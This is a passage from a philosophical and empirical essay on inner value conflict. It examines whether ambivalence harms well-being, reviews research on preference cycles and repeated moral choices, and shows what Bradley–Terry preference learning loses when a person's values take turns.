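Feldman and Hazlett answer each reason. An ambivalent person can still weigh the options and choose one. Inconsistent beliefs needn't make anyone worse off either. For example, an author may believe every sentence in her book and also reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake. As for truth, a man's life doesn't get worse when it becomes unclear whether he is bald, or improve once he is clearly bald.

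The reply about baldness shows only that such a gap in the facts needn't be bad for the person. If Frankfurt is right that the gap exists, it is still a serious problem for preference learning, because no method could discover what Joe really wants. A value fulfilment theorist can most easily use Frankfurt's point about achievement, since a person who keeps undoing their own work will fulfil less of what they value. But that point shows only that conflict has bad effects, and leaves open whether it is bad in itself.

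### Living well while divided

David Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, answers Frankfurt with the case of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who desperately loved his father and also violently hated him. The Rat Man would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Freud blamed the illness on how the patient dealt with his hatred, rather than on the ambivalence itself. The patient admitted only to the love. When he thought of his father coming to harm, he insisted this was a mere "train of thought" and not a wish, and he turned his hostility on himself and on Freud. Because he kept the two emotions apart, neither could soften the other.

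Velleman argues that Frankfurt's remedy also involves treating an unwanted feeling as something outside oneself. He accepts that Frankfurt tells people to reject the feeling openly rather than hide it from themselves, but he doubts this would have been much healthier for the Rat Man, who he thinks should have accepted his ambivalence about his father. Velleman thinks common sense supports this, since people who are angry with someone they love usually do better to let the anger mix with the love. He suspects that wholeheartedness attracts us partly because we fear our own feelings.

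One case history, written by the analyst whose theory it illustrates, is weak evidence about how people generally fare. It also concerns two emotions towards one man, and the Rat Man presumably didn't value hating his father. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends Frankfurt against a critique of this kind, arguing that it misses the best version of his view, found in his earlier work. But Davenport concedes that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression. That difference would matter a great deal to Joe. In a church that condemns his sexuality, he might find it hard to tell whether he had decided against having a partner or had only stopped letting himself think about it.

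A value fulfilment theorist can accept most of what Velleman says. Raibley wants values to respond to feelings, and on his revised theory a man who pushed his longing away would still have the mismatch that harms him. Letting feelings mix until they change is one way to reduce a conflict. So the Rat Man's story counts against a bad method of ending conflict more than against the claim that ending it would be good.

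Other defenders of ambivalence go further and argue that it is part of some good things. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that ambivalence is inherent in an important kind of forgiveness, whether of oneself or of others. If he is right, a person couldn't remove the ambivalence without losing that kind of forgiveness.

Feldman and Hazlett's main example is John, who grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he comes to care just as deeply about animals. When he returns one summer around the time of the hunt, he both wants to take part and wants not to. Feldman and Hazlett give three reasons why he wouldn't be better off wholehearted. He might feel badly alienated from whichever desire he disowned. By his own standards he would be betraying a value, because he thinks that the committed hunters and the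 committed activists are each missing something. And caring about both the traditions and the animals is so much a part of who he is that he would, in a sense, no longer be John if he became wholehearted.

The appeal to identity is the weakest of these, because people do give up things that once defined them and then have to live with having done so. The appeal resembles Frankfurt's later view that some concerns are essential to a person, which Velleman rejects. Frankfurt said that Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail, in a sense ceases to exist when he betrays his love for her. Velleman replies that the legend would lose much of its power if Agamemnon didn't survive to be murdered by his wife.

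The argument about betrayal is much better. John is ambivalent because he notices two real goods, and he could stop being ambivalent only by becoming less sensitive to one of them. Feldman and Hazlett conclude that wholeheartedness isn't an ideal people should generally pursue, because it would make someone worse off in a recognisable pattern of ordinary cases.

On Tiberius's original theory, John may be better off keeping both values, because the hunt comes only once a year and he may fulfil far more of what he values over a lifetime than if he dropped either. The later versions imply that his inner conflict is still bad for him in one respect, and Feldman and Hazlett haven't shown otherwise. They compare ambivalence to exercise, which can be painful and worthwhile, but the pain is still bad even if nobody can get fit without it. Their argument does give a reason not to advise people to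 seek unity regardless of what they must give up for it.

Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, suggests a more modest standard. He sees obvious value in having desires coherent enough that pursuing them together isn't self-defeating, but no clear case for more unity than that. A person can take pride in a job and dream of a quite different life without having to reconcile them. Tiberius's condition that values be "capable of being fulfilled together over time" is roughly the same standard, if we read it as a matter of degree. DeYoung and Tiberius's standard of "nonconflicting values" seems to require more unity, and Moran's doubt applies to that additional requirement.

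### What a choice leaves behind

Joe may choose well and still feel regret. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that conflicts of obligation are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs contradict each other, and concludes that one is false, has no reason to miss it. But someone who wants two things and can have only one may go on wanting the other, and that want can survive as regret. Williams thought an obligation can survive in the same way, even when a person was right not to act on it. Philosophers call what survives the "remainder." Marcus made a similar point about promises that a person is right to break.

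Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, uses an example from Michael Stocker to ask what we can learn about well-being from regret over a correct choice. You can spend the day lying on a beach or discussing philosophy, and the beach would be better for you. If you choose the beach, you might still reasonably regret missing the understanding you would have gained from the discussion. But nobody who correctly picks a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one regrets missing the medium, because the large has everything the medium has.

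This creates a difficulty for value fulfilment theory, which Heathwood classes among the theories that recognise only one basic kind of benefit. If only fulfilment matters to Joe's well-being and he got the larger amount, it seems he should regret missing the smaller amount no more than missing the medium milkshake. The theorist could borrow Heathwood's reply that people want particular things, not quantities of value, so a loss can justify regret because of what the person lost. Joe wanted someone to share his life with, and no amount of success in his church provides that.

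Another possible reply is that Joe should regret only that he couldn't have both. Heathwood objects that it may also be a pity that you can't have both milkshakes, but this doesn't make anyone regret turning down the smaller one.

The theorist can add that regret is often a sign that Joe still has the value. The remainder then appears in the theory as an unfulfilled value, which already counts in the assessment of his life. A harder case is one where the value itself disappears. Suppose Joe stays in his church without a partner, and after some years he stops caring about romance. Using the invented numbers from before, 10 for his faith and 8 for his love life, we can score the change in several ways:

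| How we score his life | While he values both | After he stops valuing romance |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled minus frustrated values, as in Raibley's first theory | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 |
| Fulfilled values only | 10 | 10 |
| Share of what he values that he fulfils | 10 out of 18, or 56 per cent | 100 per cent |

Joe has the same church and the same empty flat in both columns, so two of the three scores rise only because he cares about less. Sometimes caring about less is an improvement, as it probably is for a woman of forty who stops minding that she never became a chess champion. But Joe may have stopped caring because he lost hope, in which case the scores rise even though he has lost something. At the extreme, a person could abandon every value except counting blades of grass and fulfil that one perfectly.

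Tiberius's theory can be partly defended, because she looks for the greatest total fulfilment open to a person. If Joe could find a partner and a church that accepts him, he might get close to 18, and giving up on romance would be much worse. If no such life is open to him, this defence doesn't help. The theorist could then count only fulfilled values and treat the pain of frustration separately, so that people wouldn't count as better off just for wanting less. But then, apart from the pain, a man with a frustrated core value would be no worse off than one who never had the value, and Raibley would reject that.

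A total can also miss how much other values depend on the one that disappears. Feldman and Hazlett discuss Williams's idea of "ground projects", which give people a reason to go on living. If Joe's faith is one of these, giving it up could harm much more in his life than his score for faith.

### When neither life is better

Even if Joe would be better off without the conflict, it may be that neither way of ending it is better than the other. Philosophers often call values incommensurable when they have no common measure. They call two options incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual argument that options can be incomparable is the small-improvement argument.

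Suppose Joe is choosing between a celibate life in his present church and a life with a partner in a church that accepts him. He thinks hard and judges that neither is better. To test whether they are equally good, imagine an improved version of the life with a partner, in which the new church is five minutes closer to home. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The improved life with a partner is better than the original life with a partner.
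2. If the celibate life and the original life with a partner were equally good, the improved one would have to be better than the celibate life too.
3. But it isn't, because a shorter walk doesn't settle a choice between celibacy and love.
4. So the celibate life and the original life with a partner aren't equally good.

Since Joe has also judged that neither life is better, it seems that none of the three ordinary comparisons holds. One response is that he is mistaken, and that one life is better or the two are equal, but he doesn't know which. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks instead that no comparison holds in such cases. In a 2002 article, Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, but a small improvement to one needn't make it better than the other.

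John Broome and others think that the comparison is merely vague. Just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand, there may be no exact point at which improvements to the life with a partner make it better than the celibate one. If the new church were closer and friendlier, and Joe's closest friends joined it too, the life with a partner might be clearly better. In between, it would be indeterminate whether it was better, worse or equally good.

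Some comparisons between very different goods are easy, which counts against the idea that a difference in kind is enough to prevent comparison. *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* (Hambly, 2024) discusses Roger Crisp's case of two doors. Going through one gives you a minor twinge in your leg. Going through the other causes you no pain but gives a stranger an extremely painful electric shock. Most people think you should clearly accept the twinge, even though your comfort and your duty to a stranger are very different things.

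Some philosophers dispute what this shows about morality and self-interest, but in Joe's case both of the conflicting values are his own. If he had a partner, he could easily judge that saving the relationship mattered more than attending one choir practice. So he can compare his faith and his love life in some choices, even if he can't rank the two whole lives. Parity and vagueness both fit this pattern, and they are harder to tell apart because on either view Joe could reasonably say that neither life is better and that a shorter walk doesn't change this.

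In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang also proposes that when a conflict between unlike values can be settled, a more comprehensive value settles it. This value has the conflicting ones as parts and determines how much each counts in the circumstances. For example, a philosophy department might be choosing between Aye, who is quite original but knows little history, and Bea, who is very unoriginal but slightly better on history. The department should choose Aye, because Aye has more philosophical talent, which includes both originality and historical knowledge. Chang thinks that many of these comprehensive values have no name, and that a person can choose correctly without thinking about them.

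A value fulfilment theorist could propose that the comprehensive value for Joe is a good life by his own standards. It includes both his faith and his love life, but we can name it without knowing how much each contributes. Chang's proposal explains what would make a resolution rational, but she doesn't claim that every conflict has one.

Tiberius can accept this fairly easily, because she allows for a set of good lives that are roughly equal. If Joe's two lives are both in the set, he may choose either. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who takes numbers such as 10 and 8 literally, because with exact totals a tiny improvement would break any tie.

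### When feeling and judgement disagree

All of these arguments depend on knowing what Joe values, which is uncertain because of an ambiguity the Notre Dame reviewer found in Tiberius's 2018 book. When someone's feelings don't match their judgement, they may lack the value or only have trouble fulfilling it.

Suppose Joe sincerely judges that celibacy is right for him, keeps to it, and feels miserable. If his misery shows that he doesn't really value celibacy, he would lose little by giving it up, and a friend might encourage him to do so. If he does value it and his feelings only make it hard, the friend should help him bear the loneliness. The same facts about what he thinks, does and feels therefore support opposite advice, depending on how his misery is interpreted.

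A value fulfilment theorist could reply that valuing comes in degrees, so both readings may be partly right. The details of Joe's feelings would also help. If he is proud when he keeps his commitment and ashamed when he is tempted to break it, his emotions support the value even though he is lonely, but they don't if he only ever dreads being found out. Considering degrees and feelings makes the question easier to investigate, but leaves open how much well-being Joe loses when his judgement is firm and his feelings never follow. Raibley's revised theory answers that by counting the mismatch as a harm in itself, a claim that the defenders of ambivalence reject.

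The reviewer also raises the case of a person so depressed that she values nothing. Her life is clearly going badly, but it can't be failing by her own values, because she has none. Tiberius could point to the values she would have if she recovered. The reviewer suggests that people may have an emotional need to care about something, and that hers is unmet. If so, a person's good depends partly on needs that her current values don't reveal.

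### What someone would have to learn about Joe

Each of these answers changes what the learner, whether a friend, a researcher or a machine, would have to find out. If Frankfurt is right, the learner must know whether Joe accepts his desire for a partner as his own, as well as how strong it is, and must be able to report that there is no fact about what he really wants. If the defenders of ambivalence are right, the learner should be able to record that Joe is torn without treating this as an error in his answers. Advising him would also mean predicting how he would live if he stopped being torn.

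If Williams is right, the learner needs information about the option Joe turned down. Two men could make the same choice, one with lasting regret and the other with none, and a record of their choices wouldn't show the difference. If Joe later stops caring about romance, the learner would need to know that he once did and why he stopped. Otherwise it could conclude that his conflict had been successfully resolved when he had only lost hope.

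To test whether two lives are exactly equal for a person, the learner could improve one slightly and ask again. If the person now prefers the improved one, the two may have been equal. If the person still can't choose, more information or time may help. If those don't help, the lives may be on a par, or the comparison may be vague. The learner may never find out which, but it must at least let the person answer "neither".

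Answering the Notre Dame reviewer's objection requires asking Joe, more than once, what he thinks is good and, separately, how he feels about it. A single rating of how much he values celibacy would combine his conviction with his loneliness, so a middling score could mean either that he is certain celibacy is good but is miserable, or that he doesn't much care about it.

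## How do people choose when their values conflict?

Researchers have to find out what real people value, whereas we can stipulate what Joe and Bob value because they are examples. Some psychologists ask people to rate how important different values are to them, while others give people the same choice many times and count how often the answer changes. The main studies do one or the other, so none directly shows a person choosing between two core values.

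### Which values tend to conflict

The best-known theory of which values conflict comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 arranged ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action can often serve both. For example, a child who invents her own decorations for her room is being independent (self-direction) and trying something new (stimulation). Opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, are hard to pursue together. Chrystal, Karl and Fischer (2019), in *The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”*, describe two main oppositions. Openness to change conflicts with preserving tradition and order, and seeking status and success conflicts with caring about other people's welfare.

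Hundreds of studies have found roughly this structure, mostly by comparing people. Those who rate conformity higher than most tend to rate self-direction lower than most. These comparisons show which values people rarely put first together, but not who has a conflict or what it is about. The circle fits Bob quite well, since his work falls partly under achievement and his devotion to his children falls under benevolence, on the opposing side. It fits Joe less well, since his faith falls under tradition and his wish to share his life with someone could count as benevolence, which is next to tradition. Joe's values conflict because of what his particular church teaches, which a questionnaire about general values doesn't cover.

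Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, studied how values fit together within each person. They combined 13 samples from six countries, totaling 7,126 children and adolescents who reported their values two to six times. They used a statistical method to place the values and the children as points on a map, with each child near the values they rated highly, and then measured how badly each child's ratings fitted the map.

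Children whose values fitted the expected pattern poorly at the start changed their values more afterwards. The average correlations between poor fit and later change were between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers measured fit against the typical pattern in each child's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when they measured it against Schwartz's theoretical circle. The link was about as strong in young children as in teenagers.

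Daniel and colleagues call values "incoherent" when they depart from the usual pattern, whether or not they contradict each other. Achievement and power are neighbours on the circle, so a child who values achievement highly and power very little counts as less coherent, although she can work hard and let someone else be in charge. A child who rates conformity and self-direction equally highly may well have a real conflict, but she also counts as less coherent, so the measure doesn't distinguish between the two children.

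Careless answers could also explain part of the correlation. A child who ticked boxes at random would fit the pattern badly the first time and give different answers the next time, even without any conflict. Daniel and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, but they suggest that incoherence may cause a tension that children try to relieve, or that children gradually absorb the values of the people around them. They also say there is no evidence yet on whether people with more coherent value structures have greater well-being, the question that matters most to a value fulfilment theorist. Because adults' values change much more slowly than children's, the result is only weak evidence about whether Joe's conflict will resolve itself.

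### Does acting on values make people feel better?

The evidence is better on what happens when people act on their values. Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023), in *Value fulfillment and well-being*, recruited 184 people in Europe, India and Türkiye for a nine-day diary study. Every evening, participants rated how far they had acted that day on self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity, and how they had felt. The 1,434 daily reports let the researchers test whether acting on values came before feeling good or after it.

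A diary study found some evidence that acting on certain values predicts feeling better later, and that feeling good predicts acting on certain values. People who acted on self-direction, conformity or hedonism one day tended to report better mood, satisfaction, motivation and sleep the next. Acting on hedonism also predicted less stress, anxiety and depression. People who felt good one day tended to act more on achievement and stimulation the next. These effects were small, and a diary study can't rule out other causes, such as an easy week at work that improves people's mood and also makes it easier to act on their values.

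Hanel and colleagues measured how people felt, so their study doesn't test value fulfilment theory, which says that a life can go well or badly in ways that people don't feel. But acting on a value was not reliably more beneficial for people who considered that value important, which is slightly at odds with the theory. With only 184 participants, the study may have missed a real difference.

The diary also didn't ask whether acting on one value got in the way of another, so if someone reported a day of high achievement and low conformity, we can't tell whether they had to choose between the two. Chrystal and colleagues came slightly closer to the experience of conflict by asking 158 students how often they had done things that express a certain value, and how often they should have. Students who saw a larger gap reported worse feelings, and the researchers found no evidence that this depended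 on the value. A person whose core values exclude each other will always have such a gap somewhere. However, gloomy students may judge themselves more harshly, so the gap may not have caused the bad feelings.

### Looking for preference cycles

Researchers who study choices have mostly looked for the more exact kind of inconsistency, the preference cycle. It is easy to see how conflicting values could produce one. Suppose Bob compares three jobs by pay, meaning and time with his family:

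| | Pay | Meaning | Family time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | best | worst | middle |
| Job B | middle | best | worst |
| Job C | worst | middle | best |

If Bob always picks the job that is better in two of the three ways, he will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) tested whether people's preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A) when they judge options on three criteria. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". But his participants compared each pair only once, so a single careless answer or near-tie could make a person's choices look cyclic.

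Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, dealt with this problem by repeating each comparison. He counted a person as preferring A to B only if they chose A more than half the time. By that standard, he wrote, neither May nor several other researchers had found a significant violation of transitivity. So he designed options he thought would produce one.

Tversky's first experiment used five gambles, ranging in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the odds only as black sectors on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better odds when comparing gambles from opposite ends of the range. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this tendency, kept eight, and had them compare every pair 20 times over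 five weeks.

Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices. One of them chose the first gamble over the second 75 per cent of the time, the second over the third 85 per cent, the third over the fourth 80 per cent and the fourth over the fifth 85 per cent, but chose the first over the fifth only 15 per cent of the time. Another participant described using exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky asked him whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

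In the second experiment, undergraduates chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of the 36 students after screening. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if the students' underlying preferences were transitive. One student said he must have made a mistake when he saw his own cycles.

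These experiments were meant to show that people can have predictable cycles, and because of the screening, they can't be used to estimate how many people do. They are also weak evidence about conflict, because a participant could produce a cycle without feeling torn, just by ignoring small differences that add up to a large one.

### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week at whichever place is closest to where she has just taught. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but it changes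 from day to day because she teaches in different buildings.

Their model therefore assumes that a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but allows the ranking to change from one choice to the next. This still limits how often the person can make each choice. For any three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor's choices only just satisfy this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If someone chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, a mixture of transitive rankings could explain their choices only if they also chose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

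We can apply the test to the participant who chose the first gamble over the fifth only 15 per cent of the time. He chose the first over the third 70 per cent of the time, and the third over the fifth 60 per cent, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. That breaks the rule, but he made only 20 choices per pair, so the violation could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that his choices as a whole were well within what chance would produce. Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated the model significantly.

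They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, using modern versions of Tversky's gambles and two further sets, again with 20 choices per pair. Only one student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices, including May's, and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance alone would produce. The pooled data are much weaker evidence about individuals, because a group can include people with many different rankings.

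People do seem to have cyclic preferences sometimes, but mainly when someone has designed the options to produce them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox where A is likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference over these lotteries, even after they considered whether changing but transitive preferences could explain the results. For Tversky's lottery task, Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported his finding, but later research cast doubt on the evidence.

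People can have many conflicts and still show few cycles. On Sunday morning Joe might rank life in his church first, and on Friday night he might rank life with a partner first. Both rankings are transitive, so the model would fit him as well as it fits the professor, and it would also fit someone whose rankings varied at random. A learner that assumed one fixed set of scores would treat all three people's variation as error, although only Joe's comes from a conflict between things he deeply values.

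### Putting off the choice

Participants in both Tversky's experiment and the 2011 experiment had to choose one of the two gambles each time, whereas people outside the laboratory can often postpone a choice. Regenwetter and colleagues used this format to match Tversky's, but they think it is unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference when the options involve complicated trade-offs.

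In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir argued that people put off a choice when each option is better in a different way. This is closer to value conflict than a cycle is, because people wait on account of each option's merits. Carelessness also doesn't easily explain the delay, since someone who wasn't paying attention could simply pick either option.

But people have other reasons to wait, such as hoping for more information or a better offer. And sometimes waiting has the same result as choosing. If Joe puts off his decision for ten years, he will probably spend them in his church without a partner, and his behaviour will look the same as if he had chosen celibacy. Methods that accept "I cannot choose" as an answer would at least record that he hadn't decided.

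### Asking the same moral question again

The best evidence on how often people change their answers to hard questions comes from research on building people's moral views into AI systems. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependents and time spent waiting. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order.

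The researchers analysed 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second. For each repeated choice between two patients, they measured how often a person departed from their own most common answer. Someone answering at random would do so a little less than half the time. In the second study, the average was 1 per cent or less for three questions on which almost everybody agreed, and between 12 and 14 per cent for three questions that divided people. On the divisive questions, some people never changed their answer and others chose each patient half the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

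*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Among 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check, average rates of change were between 6 and 20 per cent.

These participants had nothing at stake and the patients were imaginary, so a doctor or a real patient might answer differently. The questions are also about what people think is fair to strangers, whereas Joe has to decide how to live. Still, each question requires a person to weigh several things they may care about, and because the questions were repeated, we can test some explanations of why people's answers change.

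### Conflict, noise, inattention or a change of mind?

Inattention explains little of the changes in people's answers that Boerstler and colleagues found. In their second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to correct it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, with averages of 13.7 and 9.1 seconds on one divisive question. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that people who took longer tended to be less consistent. But the least consistent group in their study answered faster than another inconsistent group, so some of its members may have been rushing.

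People change their answers more often on difficult questions. Both teams fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, used it to score the patients, and called a question difficult if the two patients' scores were close. They did not ask people how hard they found each question. Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the gap in scores and consistency on the divisive questions. Keswani and colleagues found the same tendency with a better method, because they estimated the scores from a person's answers to other questions.

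Changing an answer often doesn't by itself show that a person's values conflict, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same of anyone whose scores for the two options are close. A man who thinks two patients are equally deserving, and doesn't mind which one gets the kidney, will change his answer often. So will a man who agonises over whether a patient with three children should go ahead of one who has waited seven years, and the scores may be equally close for both men.

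Keswani and colleagues also varied the trade-offs directly, which gives the best evidence that opposing considerations matter. In the easiest pairs, the patients differed in all eight features, and seven of those features favoured the same patient. In a second kind of pair, the patients differed in only four features, with two favouring each patient. People were less consistent on the second kind even though they had fewer differences to think about, so the amount of information can't explain the result. But a trade-off also tends to bring the two patients' scores closer together, so the inconsistency could still come from near-indifference.

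Some people may have changed what they valued. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed about 74 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules, the models agreed about 88 per cent of the time. The gap between 80 and 88 per cent suggests that real people did change how they decided between sessions.

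Keswani and colleagues found that the 147 people who were most consistent in both their answers and their models tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts. Another 153 people were inconsistent on both measures and kept shifting the weight they gave to different features. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed.

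People's explanations can reveal a change of mind that would look like a random slip in a record of their choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four of the people who talked through their kidney decisions changed their minds along the way about whether a feature was relevant. One began to consider how much a patient would be able to work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it seemed to indicate quality of life.

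The kidney studies make inattention an unlikely explanation for most changed answers and give some evidence that people's priorities shift, but they can't distinguish conflict from near-indifference. The small-improvement test could help. When someone keeps changing their answer about two patients, researchers could describe one patient as living a month longer and see whether the answers stop changing.

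## What does a method that assumes consistent preferences learn from a conflicted person?

People often give different answers to the same hard question, and a single-score model reduces all of those answers to one number per option. Whether those numbers are useful depends on how the person's values combine from one choice to the next.

### Conflicts that a single score can handle

If Bob instead has 60 hours a week to divide in the square-root example, each timetable is worth √work + √family. An even split scores about 10.95, while giving all 60 hours to either one scores about 7.75. Although work and family compete for every hour, a single number per timetable describes exactly how Bob trades them off. Under the Bradley–Terry model, he would choose the even split over working all 60 hours about 96 per cent of the time. He would choose it over 40 hours of work and 20 of family, which scores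 10.80, only 54 per cent of the time, because the two are almost equally good.

A single-score model can describe a person who cares about many things. The score can depend on anything the learner can measure, including circumstances such as the ages of Bob's children. Joe's choices also fit a single score if he always puts his church first. The model works in these cases because the person weighs his values the same way every time he faces the same choice.

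But Bob's scores don't show what he is balancing. A man who cared about neither work nor family, but liked variety in his week, might have the same scores. A learner can ignore this difference if it only has to predict which timetable each man picks, but an adviser needs to know it, because a job with more varied duties might delight the man who likes variety and do nothing for Bob.

### Three values that take turns

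Giving each option a single score fails when the balance between a person's values keeps changing. For example, suppose that each time someone offers Bob two of the three jobs from the last section, he chooses by whichever value is on his mind, and that pay, meaning and family are equally likely to be that value.

| Value he follows | His ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
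| Pay | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Meaning | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Family time | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Bob chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. He has a consistent ranking at any given moment, but the ranking changes over time.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all of Bob's choices. To match how often he chooses A over B, A's score must be about 0.69 higher than B's, and to match how often he chooses B over C, B's must be about 0.69 higher than C's. That puts A about 1.39 above C, so the model predicts that Bob will choose A over C 80 per cent of the time, when he does so 33 per cent of the time. Matching a different two pairs moves the error to the remaining pair. The best fit gives all three jobs the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

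The "best" scores here are those whose predictions are closest to the true choice rates in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training finds these scores. The divergence measures the information, in bits, that a learner loses by using the wrong probabilities. Predicting 50 per cent when the truth is two thirds loses about 0.08 bits per comparison. Using the scores that put A above B above C would lose about 0.25.

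With a loss of 0.08 bits per comparison, Bob's answers to a hundred comparisons would typically be nearly 300 times more probable under his real choice rates than under the fitted model. Anyone who checked the fit would see that something was wrong, but the learner passes on only the scores, which don't show the problem.

Suppose a woman doesn't care which job she gets and tosses a coin each time. Her choice rates are 50 per cent, so the model fits her perfectly and gives her the same three equal scores as Bob. An assistant with only the scores would treat them alike, even though Bob, unlike her, would have to give up something he values whichever job he took.

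The result would be the same even if Bob were completely predictable. If he always picked the job that was better in two of the three ways, his choices would form the same cycle every time. The scores that best fit his choices would still be equal, so the model would predict what he picks no better than chance.

Some theorists exclude such a person from the start. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that individuals have no cyclic preferences because cycles would make it impossible to align an AI system with even one person. That is a reason to hope the assumption is true, but not evidence that it is. The experiments on cycles give it some support, but mostly as a claim about a person's ranking at a given moment, and a learner usually collects choices over days or months. The 2025 paper also shows that three people with different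 rankings can produce a cycle that no reward model can capture, and Bob's three values produce the same kind of cycle within one person.

### A ranking part and a circular part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows how to split any set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part that doesn't, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

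When the learner has compared every pair equally often, the split takes three steps:

1. Turn each choice rate into a strength of preference, such as the logarithm of the odds. Bob's odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1, which gives 0.69. The strength of B over A is then −0.69.
2. Give each option a score by adding up its strengths against the others and dividing by the number of options. A gets 0.69 against B and −0.69 against C, so its score is zero. So are the scores of B and C.
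3. Subtract the differences in score from the strengths. Whatever remains is the circular part.

Bob's comparisons are entirely circular, with a strength of 0.69 at each step round the loop. The woman who tosses a coin has zero in both parts, so the split distinguishes her from Bob, which the scores can't do.

Adding up preference strengths around a loop is a quick test for a circular part. If someone prefers A to B by 2 and B to C by 1, a single scale requires them to prefer A to C by 3, so going from A to B to C and back to A gives 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Bob's loop adds up to 2.08. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that an exact Bradley–Terry model exists only if every loop adds up to zero. When some pairs are missing from the data, checking sets of three isn't always enough, because every triple may pass the test while the preferences still run in a circle through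 six options.

Most real cases would be mixed. Suppose Bob thinks about pay half the time, and about meaning and family a quarter of the time each. He then chooses A over B and B over C 75 per cent of the time, and A over C half the time. The split gives scores of 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C, plus a circular part of 0.73 at each step. From the scores alone, we would expect him to choose A over C 68 per cent of the time.

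Jiang and colleagues judge how far to trust a ranking by its cyclicity ratio, the share of the squared strengths that is circular. The ratio is two thirds in this mixed case. In their test on viewers' ratings of six Netflix films, the lowest ratio they found was 0.30. They warn against dismissing the circular part as noise, partly because a single person who judges by several criteria can produce one. When the circular part is large, they see no reason to think that the ranking part is more informative.

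The split has limits as a test for conflict. Tversky's participants could have had a large circular part without feeling torn, and some deep conflicts leave no circular part. Suppose half the time Joe ranks a celibate life in his church first, a partner and an accepting church second, and a partner and no religion third, and the other half he reverses that order. In any pair of options, he chooses each one 50 per cent of the time, so his scores are equal and his circular part is zero, just as they would be for someone who doesn't care.

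*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) describes the same problem in groups. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can't be distinguished from one evenly divided between strong, opposite preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart under fairly mild conditions. The equivalent for Joe would be to ask him two questions while he is in the same frame of mind. His two answers would be correlated, unlike those of an indifferent person choosing at random.

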